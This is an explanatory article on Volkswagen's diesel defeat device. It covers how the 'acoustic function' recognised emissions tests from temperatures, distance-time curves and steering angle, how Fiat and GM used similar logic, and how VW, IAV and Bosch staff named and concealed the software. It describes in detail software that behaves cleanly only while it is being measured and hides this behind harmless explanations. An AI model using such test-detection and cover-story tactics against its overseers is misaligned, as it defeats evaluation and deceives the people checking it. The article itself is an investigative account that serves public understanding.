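# Innocent explanations for hidden software functions: Volkswagen, Uber and AI models

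## What a cover story for hidden software is

Software makers sometimes hide a function from regulators or customers and, if they have to describe it, give it a harmless description. The best-documented example comes from Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their engine software, supplied by the parts maker Bosch, contained a block whose German name translates as "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. The name suggests that the block dealt with engine noise. Contag, Li and colleagues took the software apart in *How They Did It* and found that the block detected whether the car was going through an official emissions test. The engine ran clean only while the drive looked like a test. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency, puts the number of cars with such software in the United States at about 590,000 and their nitrogen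 oxide emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard.

The software's name had some basis in its history, but it told an outsider almost nothing about what the software did. In a 2016 lawsuit reported by Fortune (2016), the State of New York traced the software to engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, who had found a way to stop large diesels from clattering at start-up and then had to deal with the extra pollution this caused.

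A *covert function* is a part of a program whose real effect its makers hide from people entitled to know it. Every large program contains things its users never hear about, but most of these are not covert, because users have no right to know about them. US law required carmakers to describe and justify to the EPA every device that adjusts emission controls according to conditions such as speed or temperature. Volkswagen's function was covert because the company hid its effect from the EPA, even though Bosch's documentation included a diagram of the whole block for the engineers who had to set it up.

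A *cover story* is a harmless purpose that someone claims for a function whose real or main purpose is different. A *dual-purpose function* serves both a legitimate purpose and an undisclosed one. A *trigger* is the condition that makes a program switch from one behaviour to another.

Software for cheating a test needs two parts, which Contag and colleagues call "Monitor" and "Modify". The monitoring part checks whether the conditions rule out an official test, and the modifying part changes the machine's behaviour if they do. General Motors had a crude version in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. The monitoring part checked only whether the air conditioning was on, because laboratories at the time tested cars with it off. With the air conditioning on, the engine received a richer mixture of fuel and air, which addressed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide over the legal limit. GM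 paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

The monitoring can be quite inaccurate as long as it errs toward detecting a test. If the software mistakes an ordinary drive for a test, the car only runs clean for longer than its maker would like, whereas the opposite mistake gets the maker caught. The designers of the Cadillac and Volkswagen software therefore let the engine stop running clean only when some reading ruled out a test.

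### Diesel exhaust and the laboratory test

A diesel engine compresses air in the cylinder and then injects fuel, which ignites by itself. The fuel and air mix unevenly, which leaves soot and gives diesels their knocking sound. The high pressure and temperature also make nitrogen react with surplus oxygen to form nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to breathe.

Engineers can lower NOx by exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine. The engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine and the exhaust treatment, continually adjusts a valve that controls how much goes back. More recirculation produces more soot. A filter in the exhaust catches the soot, but it fills up, and roughly every 500 km the engine has to burn it clean, which takes 10 to 15 minutes and usually extra fuel. According to New York's complaint, which Contag and colleagues cite,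 Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the company had to meet a standard of 120,000. Keeping NOx down therefore uses more fuel and wears out parts sooner.

A defender of low recirculation could point out that each cleaning of the filter releases a burst of NOx, so the extra cleaning that comes with more recirculation offsets a little of the reduction in NOx. In *The VW NOx Emissions Group Litigation* (2020), a claim by about 91,000 owners and lessees in England's High Court of Justice, Mr Justice Waksman observed in passing that cleaning is so infrequent and brief that it barely affects a car's average emissions.

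Volkswagen handled the trade-off by keeping two sets of settings in the control unit. Mode 1 used more recirculation and produced less NOx, and the cars passed the NEDC, the standard European laboratory driving test of the time, in this mode. Mode 2 used less recirculation. The two sides in the English case agreed that engineers had optimised it for "comfort", which covered noise, vibration, fuel economy and reliable cleaning of the filter. Mode 2 did offer drivers a quieter car, but a car that ran in it during the test would have failed the NOx part.

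A car's control unit has no camera and no information about where the car is, but it can recognize a laboratory test because the test is standardized. Regulators want every model to face the same conditions, and they want independent parties to be able to repeat the measurement. The car therefore stands on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds it in place while its wheels turn, and the driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The American city test, FTP-75, always lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km at an average of 34.12 km/h. A programmer can use the schedule to write software that checks whether a drive matches it.

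The European cars made that comparison in stages. Mode 1 required a cold start, with the coolant typically between about 18 and 50 °C, the oil and outside air between about 18 and 32 °C, and an altitude below roughly 1,000 metres. Laboratories meet those conditions, but so do many mild mornings. In some cars the control unit then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed, and kept Mode 1 on only while the two stayed within a range that included the NEDC. Pressing the accelerator beyond a set point also ended Mode 1. Once the engine switched to Mode 2, it stayed there until the next start that met the conditions for Mode 1. Later versions of the software also checked the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer a car during a test on rollers.

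These conditions give reason to doubt the acoustic label. Software for quieting a cold engine might sensibly check temperatures at start-up, but it is very hard to think of a noise problem that depends on whether the car has covered the distance a government test prescribes for that second.

A regulator who only repeats the official test will never see the other mode. Contag and colleagues describe such software as code that "tests for the tester". Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of diesel cars on the road and finding that the results did not match the laboratory's.

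### How a stated purpose can relate to the real one

Sometimes the stated purpose is false from the start. In 2014 Volkswagen issued a software update for its American diesels, and its employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars. In the statement of facts it accepted in its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that this was untrue and that employees knew the update used the steering angle to recognise emissions tests more reliably. The claim still had a little truth in it. Engineers suspected that the cheating software was keeping some cars in test mode on the road, which they weren't designed for, and that the strain was breaking exhaust parts. Recognising tests more reliably would spare those parts.

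A real function can also be put to another use later. Uber, for example, also used its fraud-prevention tool, Greyball, on city inspectors. The acoustic function that Volkswagen's engineers adapted for American cars in 2006 is a less clear example. The noise problem at Audi was real, but according to New York, Audi's software was already hiding excess emissions before Volkswagen borrowed it. Explanations that cite a function's original purpose are hard to refute because the company can produce genuine documents about that purpose.

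In other cases the stated purpose is real, but the makers don't disclose the software's effect. Apple, for example, slowed iPhones with worn batteries to prevent sudden shutdowns, but had not explained this to their owners. The Cadillac software may be another example. Curing a stall is a good reason to change the fuel mixture, though Contag and colleagues do not record what GM had told regulators about the consequences.

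Volkswagen does not belong in this category, even though the nitrogen oxides were, in a sense, an unwelcome side effect of the engineers' pursuit of economy, comfort and a filter that lasted. A company that merely preferred Mode 2 for its drivers would not have needed a trigger based on a corridor drawn around the official test. The corridor contributes nothing to economy or comfort and serves only to make the car behave differently for the regulator. The GM case is less clear, since drivers also have ordinary reasons to turn on the air conditioning, and an engine may have ordinary reasons to need a different mixture when they do.

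Sometimes there is no explanation until somebody asks for one. In the West Virginia road tests, published in 2014, two of the three cars, both Volkswagens, emitted NOx at up to about 40 times the limit. On 1 October that year, Volkswagen employees met the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, and blamed the excess on driving patterns and technical issues. The company later admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that these reasons were false. The software was already years old, and these reasons had played no part in writing it. Dates showing that the software came first are the best evidence against this kind of explanation.

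### Who hears the explanation

To say that Volkswagen's software was "secret" leaves out from whom, and the company's account of it varied a good deal with the listener.

The staff who build hidden software need a name for it, and they can usually see what it does. Bosch's documentation describes one piece of the acoustic logic as additional "customer-specific" corrections for the pilot injections, the small early doses of fuel. That description is accurate but doesn't reveal the purpose. Yet in May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer was already warning colleagues by email that the acoustic function was "pure" cycle-beating, the trade's term for gaming a test. A bland name is more a euphemism than a deception for readers like him, who already know what the function does.

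Internal names can also describe a function more plainly than a company does in public. In Bosch's documentation for the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found two sets of logic for cleaning a NOx-trapping catalyst, one labeled "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". The software allowed the "homologation" logic to start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds after engine start, about as long as the standard tests last. Contag and colleagues conclude that this amounts to a defeat device, the legal term for a design element that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal use. Fiat Chrysler had said in a February 2016 press release that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

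Regulators and courts are a different audience because their acceptance of an explanation has legal effect. The law allows manufacturers to weaken emission controls for some reasons, such as protecting the engine, so a company has a strong incentive to describe its software in those terms. In the English litigation, the judge ordered a full explanation of why the software was there. Volkswagen's solicitors replied in August 2019 that certain engineers had struggled to meet the NOx standard in the time available, and that the software "enabled them to meet the standard" and to optimise for customer comfort when the cars were not being tested.

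Mr Justice Waksman of the High Court of Justice found this "less than illuminating". He wrote that the "obvious truth" was that the software existed so that the cars could gain type approval, the official certification a model needs before it can be sold in the EU. The two accounts are closer than his irritation suggests, because the solicitors conceded nearly everything in their letter, including that the comfort applied when no test was under way. They still used the flattering word "met", although the cars met the standard only while someone was measuring.

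The public got no explanation of the software because it did not know the software existed. Volkswagen sold the cars in America under the slogan "clean diesel", and the company has admitted that the supervisors behind the campaign knew engineers had designed the cars to evade the tests. Buyers had no document to check and no right to see the code. They learned about the software in September 2015, when the EPA and the California Air Resources Board made their findings public in the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

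## Audi's acoustic function and its use in Volkswagen's diesel cars

The acoustic function was named for the clatter that diesel engines made when they started. Around 1999, when this noise was common, Audi's engineers in Neckarsulm, Germany, were working on a large V6 diesel for luxury cars. Most of what the public knows about their remedy comes from lawsuits that New York, Maryland and Massachusetts filed against Volkswagen in July 2016. The states could draw on internal documents and employees' testimony, but their account is still one party's allegation. In remarks quoted in Fortune's *New York Piles on Volkswagen With Another Lawsuit Over 'Dieselgate'* (2016), a Volkswagen spokeswoman called the claims "essentially not new" and regretted the suits, without confirming or denying the states' account.

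According to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Complaint for Civil Penalties*, Audi softened the knock with pilot injection, a small early dose of fuel that makes the pressure in the cylinder build up more gently. But using pilot injection at start-up pushed the engine over the European emission limits in the laboratory. Audi kept it and added software that recognised the European test and switched pilot injection off during the test. The company sold V6 diesels with this software in Europe from 2004 to 2008, and called the software the "Acoustic Function" because pilot injection made the engine quieter.

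If Maryland's account is right, the name "acoustic function" described only the half of the software that Audi had no reason to hide, which gave owners a quiet start. The hidden half turned the quiet start off whenever the car was in a test laboratory, and did nothing to reduce noise.

### The conditions that Audi's software checked

Audi later had to explain the function to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves vehicle models. The KBA commissioned an expert assessment, *Gutachten zur Bewertung der "AUDI-Akustikfunktion"* (2017), to find out whether the function could recognise a test and whether Audi could justify it as engine protection. The assessment includes the function's values.

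Audi and Bosch call the acoustic function "active" when the car is in its low-emission state, as it is during laboratory tests. Audi told the KBA that the function became active only if the coolant, engine oil and fuel were all between 18 and 33 °C when the engine started. The air pressure also had to be above 930 millibars, which excludes places higher than roughly 700 metres.

Before a European emissions test, technicians bring the car to a temperature between 20 and 30 °C, so all three liquids are in that range when the engine starts. Audi's temperature window extended two degrees below that range and three degrees above it. The KBA's expert thought the extra degrees made sense as an allowance for measurement error.

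The temperature window is a very odd way to control noise. If the active function meant no pilot injection, as Maryland alleged, the engine would be quiet when started at 10 °C, clatter at 22 °C, and be quiet again at 40 °C. An engineer who cared only about noise would have no reason to make the engine noisier in the middle of the range, where officials measure exhaust.

Audi stressed that the function switched off after a set number of engine revolutions, 25,000 to 32,000 depending on the setting, and not after a set time. The expert replied that the two are nearly equivalent, because the test prescribes the car's speed at every second and the gear is also known, so a programmer can calculate in advance how many times the engine will have turned by the end. The figures support his argument, since the NEDC lasts 1,180 seconds and 25,000 to 32,000 revolutions in that time average about 1,270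 to 1,630 a minute, which is plausible for a diesel in a gentle test with a good deal of idling.

Volkswagen's staff had described Audi's software more simply on a slide. They wrote that the function ended after about 1,200 seconds, 20 seconds longer than the test, or when the driver held the accelerator past a threshold, such as 60 per cent, for a couple of seconds.

The KBA also ran two cars with this V6 through the test, an Audi A8 and a Volkswagen Touareg, each with the function switched on and then off. Both emitted more NOx with it off. The A8 still met the limit and the Touareg did not, so Maryland's claim that Audi needed the software to pass holds only for the Touareg. On the A8 the difference showed mainly in the last part of the test, after the engine had warmed up and long after any start-up clatter.

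Audi listed temperatures, air pressure and the revolution counter as inputs to its first version. The early Bosch diagrams that Contag and colleagues examined show the same inputs and none for steering. They found a steering-wheel check only in Volkswagen Passat software from December 2014, and Maryland also mentioned steering in connection with the Passat but not with Audi's V6. Some press accounts say Audi's first version monitored the steering wheel, but the technical documents are better evidence, and those accounts may have confused it with the Passat version.

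### Volkswagen takes over the function

Volkswagen's engineers in Wolfsburg needed the function for a problem unrelated to noise. They wanted to sell a new two-litre diesel in the United States, where the NOx limits were stricter than in Europe. Maryland alleged that they first considered selective catalytic reduction, which removes NOx by spraying a urea solution into the exhaust. A competitor, Mercedes-Benz, licensed the technology then available, and every car, including the small Jetta, would have needed room for a tank of the fluid. In 2006 they chose a simpler in-house system, a trap that stores NOx in a catalytic converter. The engine has to clean the trap regularly by running briefly on extra fuel.

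Cleaning the trap as often as the American limits required would have added to the soot from exhaust gas recirculation, and the particulate filter would have failed too early. Maryland alleged that in late 2006, as a production deadline approached, the engineers adapted Audi's acoustic function to avoid this problem, with their managers' approval. They must have been discussing it earlier, since a Volkswagen engineer had criticised the function by email in May of that year.

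During a test the adapted software cleaned the trap much more often and recirculated more exhaust than it did on the road. Maryland said the resulting NOx on the road was 15 to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold more than 300,000 cars of this first generation in the United States, including Jettas, Golfs and Audi A3s.

So the name "acoustic function" passed to a car whose two states differed mainly in soot and nitrogen oxides. Audi's effort to reduce noise explains why it had software that recognised tests and why Volkswagen could borrow that software ready-made, but not why Volkswagen wanted it.

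### The "customer-specific acoustic condition" step by step

Contag and colleagues worked out the acoustic function's logic from Bosch's function sheets, the manuals that document each block of the control unit's software. They got the sheets from websites where car tuners trade them, so they could not be certain that every page was genuine. But they checked the acoustic logic against the program code, and it matched. In a 2009 manual for a control unit used in the Passat, the function is on page 3,102 of 8,771.

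Bosch wrote the program, and the carmaker set its constants. For example, the sheets show a comparison with a temperature limit but leave the limit for the carmaker to set. The same block of code could therefore behave quite differently in two cars. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code.

The block produces a single signal. When the signal is 1, the engine runs as it does in a test, and when it is 0, the engine runs as it does on the road. The signal can change to 1 only while the engine is starting, when the control unit checks the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure. If any of these is outside its limits, the signal stays at 0 for the whole drive.

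Once the signal is 1, the software checks whether to reset it to 0. Versions before May 2007 had two working ways to do this. One used a revolution counter like Audi's. The other reset the signal a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point. (The diagram has a third input, which has no effect in practice.) These conditions are crude, but a company could perhaps have defended them, because an engine that has turned some tens of thousands of times is warm and a driver who presses hard on the pedal isn't listening for a faint knock.

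In a software version from May 2007, Contag and colleagues found a check that is harder to defend. The control unit measures how far the car has driven and how much time has passed since it first exceeded a certain low speed. It compares the distance with a minimum and a maximum for that time, which the carmaker has stored as two curves, one slightly below and one slightly above the distance a car on an official test would have covered. If the real distance is ever outside these limits, the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive.

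*Sachverständige Beurteilung von Abschalteinrichtungen und sonstigen Manipulationen der NOX-Abgasreinigung* (Bönninger, 2016), an expert statement for a German parliamentary inquiry, shows such a pair of curves from a Volkswagen Golf. Bönninger read the stored values from the control unit's data, converted them to kilometres and seconds, and plotted them. The NEDC's line runs between the two curves from start to finish.

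The May 2007 version had five pairs of curves, each for a different speed profile. Versions from 2009 had seven pairs, and later ones had ten. The software cancels the signal only when the car has left every profile. A carmaker that did not need a profile could disable it by storing limits that no drive could satisfy. Bönninger found that the number of curves in use varied with the country and the software version, because the tests varied.

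Some of these profiles fit their test closely, while others are loose. In the Passat software of December 2014, one profile matches the American city test and little else. One of the additional three is wide enough to fit ten known test cycles, including the NEDC and tests from Japan and the United States, so it will also fit many ordinary journeys.

In the same software, the three additional profiles come with a steering check. According to the reconstruction that Contag and colleagues made from the code, the check rules a profile out if the driver turns the wheel more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for a second. The count resets if the wheel comes back sooner, so a brief turn doesn't rule the profile out. They found the check in only four software versions, all for the Passat and all released on 3 December 2014, when the California Air Resources Board was already investigating. Audi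 models with software released that month had no steering check and recognised fewer tests. The steering check and the wide profiles seem to belong together, because the wide profiles let the software recognise more tests and the check kept it from mistaking ordinary driving for a test.

### One car in the laboratory and on the road

Suppose a European Volkswagen with this engine has stood overnight at 22 °C in a test laboratory near sea level. The limits in this example are the typical ones that both sides agreed on in the English High Court case.

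The control unit is always in Mode 2, the road setting, when the technician turns the key. Before the engine fires, the unit reads the sensors. The coolant, fuel, oil and outside air are all at 22 °C, which is within their limits (about 18 to 40 °C for fuel), and the air pressure is above 890 hectopascals. The unit therefore switches to Mode 1, and the engine starts with plenty of exhaust going back into the cylinders.

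The technician now follows the schedule. After ten minutes the car has covered about 3 km, which falls between the software's two curves. The schedule never includes a hard push on the accelerator. After 1,180 seconds the car has covered about 11 km and is still in Mode 1. The laboratory has measured the car only in Mode 1, and the car passes.

The next week the owner starts the same car in a garage that is also at 22 °C. The sensors give the same readings, so the engine again starts in Mode 1. The owner drives through town for five minutes at an average of 20 km/h and covers 1.7 km, close to what the test requires. So far the car is as clean as it was in the laboratory, and nothing the software has measured distinguishes this drive from the test.

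Then the owner reaches an open road and drives at 80 km/h. Five minutes later the car has covered more than 8 km, while a car on the test would have covered 3 km. During those five minutes, the distance crosses the upper curve of the NEDC profile. If the software also holds profiles for faster tests, Mode 1 may last a little longer, until the distance is outside all of them. The signal then goes to 0 and the engine changes to Mode 2. The fuel pressure falls and the valve lets less exhaust back into the cylinders, so NOx emissions rise.

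A traffic jam would have had the same result, because a car that stands still falls below the lower curve. Accelerating sharply to overtake could have ended Mode 1 sooner.

The owner stops for half an hour and starts the car again. The coolant is now well above 50 °C, so the control unit stays in Mode 2, and the engine will not run clean again until it has cooled down. On a winter morning at 5 °C, the control unit would not have entered Mode 1 at all. If an owner drives mostly in cold weather or on fast roads, the car almost never controls its emissions as it did in the laboratory.

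In one control-unit program that Contag and colleagues examined, the permitted range for coolant, fuel and oil temperatures was −50 to 140 °C. Any engine that starts is within that range, so the temperature check had no effect. The air-pressure limit, 795 hectopascals, excluded only places above about 2,000 metres, so the car could begin in its test state after almost any start. The program therefore relied almost entirely on the distance curves to recognise the test. A possible reason for the wide temperature range is that the American city test includes a hot start as well as a cold one, so software that required a cold engine could miss part of it. Because the program's temperature check did not distinguish a cold engine from a warm one, the program is even harder to explain as a remedy for cold-engine noise.

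### What the signal controlled

The signal's earliest use, which plausibly concerned noise, was to change how much fuel went into the pilot injections. The control unit added a fixed correction to the quantity when the signal was 1 and a correction that varied with engine speed when it was 0. Contag and colleagues infer from the signal's name and this first use that Bosch introduced it to adjust injection.

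Each manual also lists the parts of the software that use a given signal. Contag and colleagues compared these lists in manuals dated from June 2005 to July 2009 and saw the signal spread to more parts of the software. The manuals are for several control units, not successive versions of one car, and a listing means only that the signal could affect that part if the carmaker chose suitable settings.

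| Date of the manual | Test profiles in the acoustic condition | Parts of the software that use the signal |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | none | injection, fuel-rail pressure |
| May 2007 | 5 | injection |
| February 2008 | 5 | injection, air control, particulate filter |
| May 2008 | 5 | injection, air control, particulate filter, urea dosing |
| January 2009 | 7 | nine parts, including injection and air control |
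| March 2009 | 7 | ten parts, now also the particulate filter |

Air control, which first appears in September 2007, is the important addition because it determines how much exhaust the engine recirculates. It sets a target for how much fresh air the cylinder takes in, and exhaust fills the rest. The signal selects which set of targets applies. In the file that carmakers use to adjust the settings, the German description of the signal means "status of the acoustic condition", while the description of the table it controls means "exhaust strategy". Anyone who compared the two entries could see that the acoustic condition was choosing an exhaust strategy. A later survey of several hundred firmware files confirmed that Volkswagen usually used the option.

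According to the KBA's expert, the function in Audi's 2004–2008 cars already worked through exhaust recirculation as well as injection, but the Bosch manuals from 2005 and 2006 list only injection and rail pressure. These accounts can both be true because, at least in the 2009 version, the air-control software chose its settings partly by how many pilot injections were active, so a change to the injections could alter the recirculation without any direct link. If Audi's software worked that way too, the acoustic function affected more than noise from early on, and Volkswagen later made the connection to recirculation explicit.

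Urea dosing was the use of the signal least related to acoustics. Maryland alleged that when Audi prepared its three-litre SUVs for the American market, the urea tanks were too small. An EPA rule tied refills to the service interval, which Audi and Volkswagen had set at 10,000 miles, and the tanks would run out sooner at the dose needed to meet the emissions limits. The companies could have fitted larger tanks or asked owners to come in more often, as some competitors did at 7,500 or even 5,000 miles. Instead, Maryland claimed, they again used test recognition, giving the cars the full dose during a test and a reduced dose on the road, where they emitted about nine times the permitted NOx. The Passat, which had the same shortage of space, got half the dose outside the test.

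It is very hard to connect any of this with sound, because a smaller dose of urea saves fluid and a workshop visit but does not make the engine quieter. The name kept some of its original meaning, since the road setting of the European cars was also tuned for comfort, including less noise and vibration. But under the 2009 logic, a car that met the "acoustic condition" was in the setting without this tuning.

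A name can go out of date like this innocently, because programmers often reuse an existing signal and keep its label to avoid changing every place that refers to it. The label alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone meant to deceive. The distance curves are much better evidence, because somebody had to work them out from the test schedule and store them in the car.

### Fiat's plainer labels

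Bosch sold the same family of control units to Fiat Chrysler for the diesel Fiat 500X. Contag and colleagues searched the Fiat's manual and program for Volkswagen's device and found neither the acoustic condition nor any distance curves. They judged a different part of the Fiat's software to be a defeat device, and its name described its purpose much more openly.

The 500X stores NOx in a catalyst that fills up in 30 to 300 seconds. The engine empties it by running on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses extra fuel and adds soot. Two sets of rules, labelled "homologation" and "real driving", determine when this happens. Their signal names include the abbreviations "Hmlg" and "Rd", so a programmer sees the distinction repeatedly in the code.

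Both sets of rules can trigger a cleaning of the catalyst, but the carmaker can give them different settings. In the car's program, the homologation rules could trigger a cleaning at most every five minutes, and only until the engine had run for 1,600 seconds or used 1.3 litres of fuel. After that, only the real-driving rules applied, and the catalyst was cleaned less often. The software relied on official tests being short rather than recognising them, so the car would have stayed clean throughout a twenty-minute commute but not throughout a motorway drive.

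A time limit is easier to defend than a distance curve, because an engine does behave differently in its first half hour. But the supplier's manual calls the 1,600 seconds homologation, which removes most of that advantage. A company that wanted to explain them as a warm-up period would have to account for that label.

Contag and colleagues read the diagram as requiring all the conditions for a homologation cleaning to hold at once, so that the homologation rules trigger no cleaning after the time limit. But according to Bosch's written explanation beside the diagram, any one of four conditions is enough, and the time limit is only one of them. On that reading, the homologation rules could sometimes trigger a cleaning after 1,600 seconds. However, Contag and colleagues report that their main findings agree with the KBA's own tests of the car, which is a good reason to prefer their reading.

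Fiat's function was hidden from outsiders despite its plain labels, which were in a manual of more than 12,000 pages that Bosch wrote for its customer and did not publish. A week after Fiat Chrysler's denial of February 2016, the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe alleged that the 500X exceeded emissions limits. Fiat Chrysler had still not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their analysis in 2017.

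## What Volkswagen's and Bosch's staff called the software and were told about it

The Fiat 500X's software had plain labels in a manual that outsiders never saw. Volkswagen's manuals gave its software a harmless name, but its engineers also used blunter names among themselves. IAV, a Berlin engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned, helped to design the software for the American cars and later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In its *Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice, IAV admitted that its staff and Volkswagen's had called the software the "acoustic function", "switch logic", "cycle beating" or "emissions-tight mode", among other names.

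"Acoustic function" is the only one of these names that suggests a purpose unrelated to emissions. "Cycle beating" directly describes the software's purpose. "Emissions-tight mode" describes the engine's state during a test without mentioning the test, and "switch logic" would fit almost any program. An engineer who used all four names can't have believed that the software dealt with noise. But IAV's list doesn't show who used which name, and an employee who came across only "acoustic function" would not have learned from it what the software did.

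The evidence about what people understood varies in strength. Volkswagen, IAV and James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, pleaded guilty in the United States and accepted detailed statements of fact. Lawyers worded those statements, so their repeated use of "defeat device" doesn't show that staff used the term at the time. The statements are better evidence where they quote an email or a name staff used for the software. The American evidence on Bosch consists of allegations in civil complaints, in which car owners and state attorneys general described its internal documents. Bosch denied some of the claims and settled others.

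### The slide that filed the function under emissions

The Volkswagen slide that summarised Audi's software has both the harmless name and a plainer description. The KBA's expert reproduced it in *Gutachten zur Bewertung der "AUDI-Akustikfunktion" als zulässigen oder unzulässigen Eingriff* (2017). Its heading is "Abgasmaßnahmen CR: Fahrsituationserkennung" ("emission measures, common rail: recognition of the driving situation"). Common rail is the injection system in these diesels. Below the heading, the slide's author again called the software recognition of the driving situation and added "Akustikfunktion" in brackets and quotation marks. According to the slide, the temperature and pressure limits were for recognising ambient conditions relevant to emissions.

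Whoever made the slide therefore treated "acoustic function" as a nickname and grouped the software with exhaust-related measures. At least some people at Volkswagen could learn from an ordinary presentation that the function was related to emissions.

The slide is still not candid. A "driving situation" could be a hill or a traffic jam, and the heading doesn't mention a test. An emissions engineer would have understood the meaning from the time limit further down, but a manager who read only the heading might not have.

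### The decisions of 2006 and 2007

The statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen contains the company's admissions, beginning with the email of 17 May 2006 that called Audi's software "pure" cycle-beating. The sender told colleagues that, in the current settings for the American engine, the "acoustic function" was nearly always active in the logic that enables pilot injection, and that they could not use it "like this".

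His readers evidently knew the software by its harmless name, since he used the name without explaining it. He was writing about pilot injection, where the software had a real connection with noise, but he still described it as a way to beat the test. He may have objected only to that version of the software, because "like this" does not rule out one that was harder to spot. Volkswagen's statement summarises the email as a caution against using the software in its current form.

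That autumn, lower-ranking engineers objected to the software, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development. In about November 2006 employees briefed him on what the software was for and how it worked, so nobody at that meeting could still have thought the function was there to quiet the engine. According to the statement, he decided to go ahead and told those present, "in sum and substance, not to get caught".

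In the same month a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV engineer to help with the design. IAV admitted that on about 10 November one of its employees wrote the documentation for a change to the "acoustic function" that would turn it into the cheating software. The plea doesn't describe the change. The change may have introduced the distance curves, since the earliest software in which Contag and colleagues found them dates from six months later. If so, the specification kept the old name even though its contents made no sense as a way to reduce noise.

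IAV's and Volkswagen's engineers held a two-day meeting in February 2007 on whether the engine could meet the American limits at all. In 2006 and 2007 they also went on test drives in California to check that the software was working properly, which they could not have done without knowing when it was supposed to switch.

It is less certain when one IAV manager learned what the software was for. The firm admitted that he knew "no later than 2008", when his staff gave him a detailed summary. He took the summary to a Volkswagen manager, who approved the use of the software, and he then had Volkswagen's requests about it routed through himself. The date leaves open the possibility that he had supervised the work for a year or two while knowing the software only as an acoustic function, but this is hard to believe, because IAV also admitted that its employees helped to create it at a manager's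 direction.

Liang had worked in diesel development in Wolfsburg since 1983. In his own agreement, the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted attending meetings with the EPA on 19 March 2007 and the California Air Resources Board two days later, while the software was still in development. His colleagues described the emission controls in detail but deliberately left out the planned software, so they did not need a harmless name for it. Liang knew that they were deceiving the officials.

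Volkswagen has admitted that on 5 October 2007 the new head of engine development presided over a contentious meeting and authorised the team to proceed with the project, although he knew that the engine could pass the American tests only with the software. Volkswagen's American dealers later sued the company and Bosch. In the *VW Franchise Dealer Second Amended and Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2017), filed by the law firm Hagens Berman, they alleged that on about 17 October the head of engine development and other executives received slides that described the software in explicit engineering terms, and that he replied: "We shall never present this anywhere and will also not distribute it."

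If the dealers are right, he objected to describing the software plainly in a document that might be passed on. The same software could appear in specifications and in Bosch's manuals as an acoustic function, and nobody had to stop those from circulating. Volkswagen admitted that, a month later, he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with California's governor at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

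### What Bosch's staff wrote

Bosch programmed the function and Volkswagen set its values, so Bosch's staff could have known the logic without knowing how Volkswagen would use it. The American owners who sued both companies alleged that Bosch's staff did know how it would be used. Automotive News' *Bosch sought VW legal cover for defeat device in 2008, plaintiffs charge* (2016) describes a version of the lawsuit with earlier redactions removed. In it, the owners' lawyers alleged that a Volkswagen employee emailed four people at Bosch as early as July 2005 about emissions measurements from cars with the "Akustikfunktion", in connection with American rules. If so, the recipients saw the name next to exhaust readings ten months before the Volkswagen engineer's warning about cycle-beating.

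The lawyers also alleged that in March 2007, the month of Liang's meetings with the regulators, a Bosch employee asked Volkswagen to remove the description of the function from U.S. specification sheets for the fuel pump. Volkswagen's developers soon confirmed that the American documentation would not list it. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Abatement, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* similarly alleged that Bosch agreed to remove references to the illegal devices from its formal software documentation for Volkswagen's cars.

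A pump's data sheet may have been the wrong place to describe the function, so the 2007 email proves little by itself. California's allegation is harder to explain innocently, because formal software documentation should describe what the software does. If the allegation is true, people at both companies doubted that the harmless-sounding name would keep an American reader from questioning the function, and preferred to leave the function out of the documentation.

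The owners' most serious allegation is that Bosch, in a letter of 2 June 2008, demanded that Volkswagen cover the liability Bosch expected from the use of the "defeat device", which the owners' lawyers said was Bosch's own term. AFP (2016) reported that the lawyers also claimed Bosch knew the software was illegal. Volkswagen apparently refused, and Bosch went on developing the function for another seven years. The lawyers conceded that they lacked a full record of what followed the letter. A month before the unredacted filing, Bosch's lawyers had dismissed the owners' claims as "wild and unfounded", according to Fortune (2016).

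If the lawyers described the letter correctly, Bosch used different terms for the same code in the letter and in its manual. The manual of January 2009, written seven months after the letter, still had an "acoustic condition", now with more test profiles than before. An engineer who had read only the manual would have understood the code very differently from a lawyer who had read only the letter.

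Bosch seems to have relied more on a division of responsibility than on ignorance. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Complaint* (2019), which drew on Bosch's documents and its staff's testimony, alleged that Bosch understood Volkswagen would probably use the software illegally. Bosch's position was that it could not be legally responsible as long as the customer made the final settings. California made the same allegation in almost the same words. Bosch would not have needed to argue that the customer was responsible if it had really thought the function was for noise.

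Elsewhere in its complaint, Virginia alleged only that Bosch "knew or should have known", a wording that also covers careless ignorance. The only warnings by Bosch staff that it alleged were about Fiat Chrysler's American diesels. According to the complaint, some employees told colleagues, managers and Fiat Chrysler that certain functions needed to be disclosed or were illegal. Bosch agreed to a consent order before Virginia filed the complaint, so no trial tested the allegations.

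### Cars that stayed in test mode

When exhaust parts failed in some of the American cars in about 2012, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were stuck in "dyno" mode, the test setting. To tell a manager this, they had to explain that the cars had a setting for tests.

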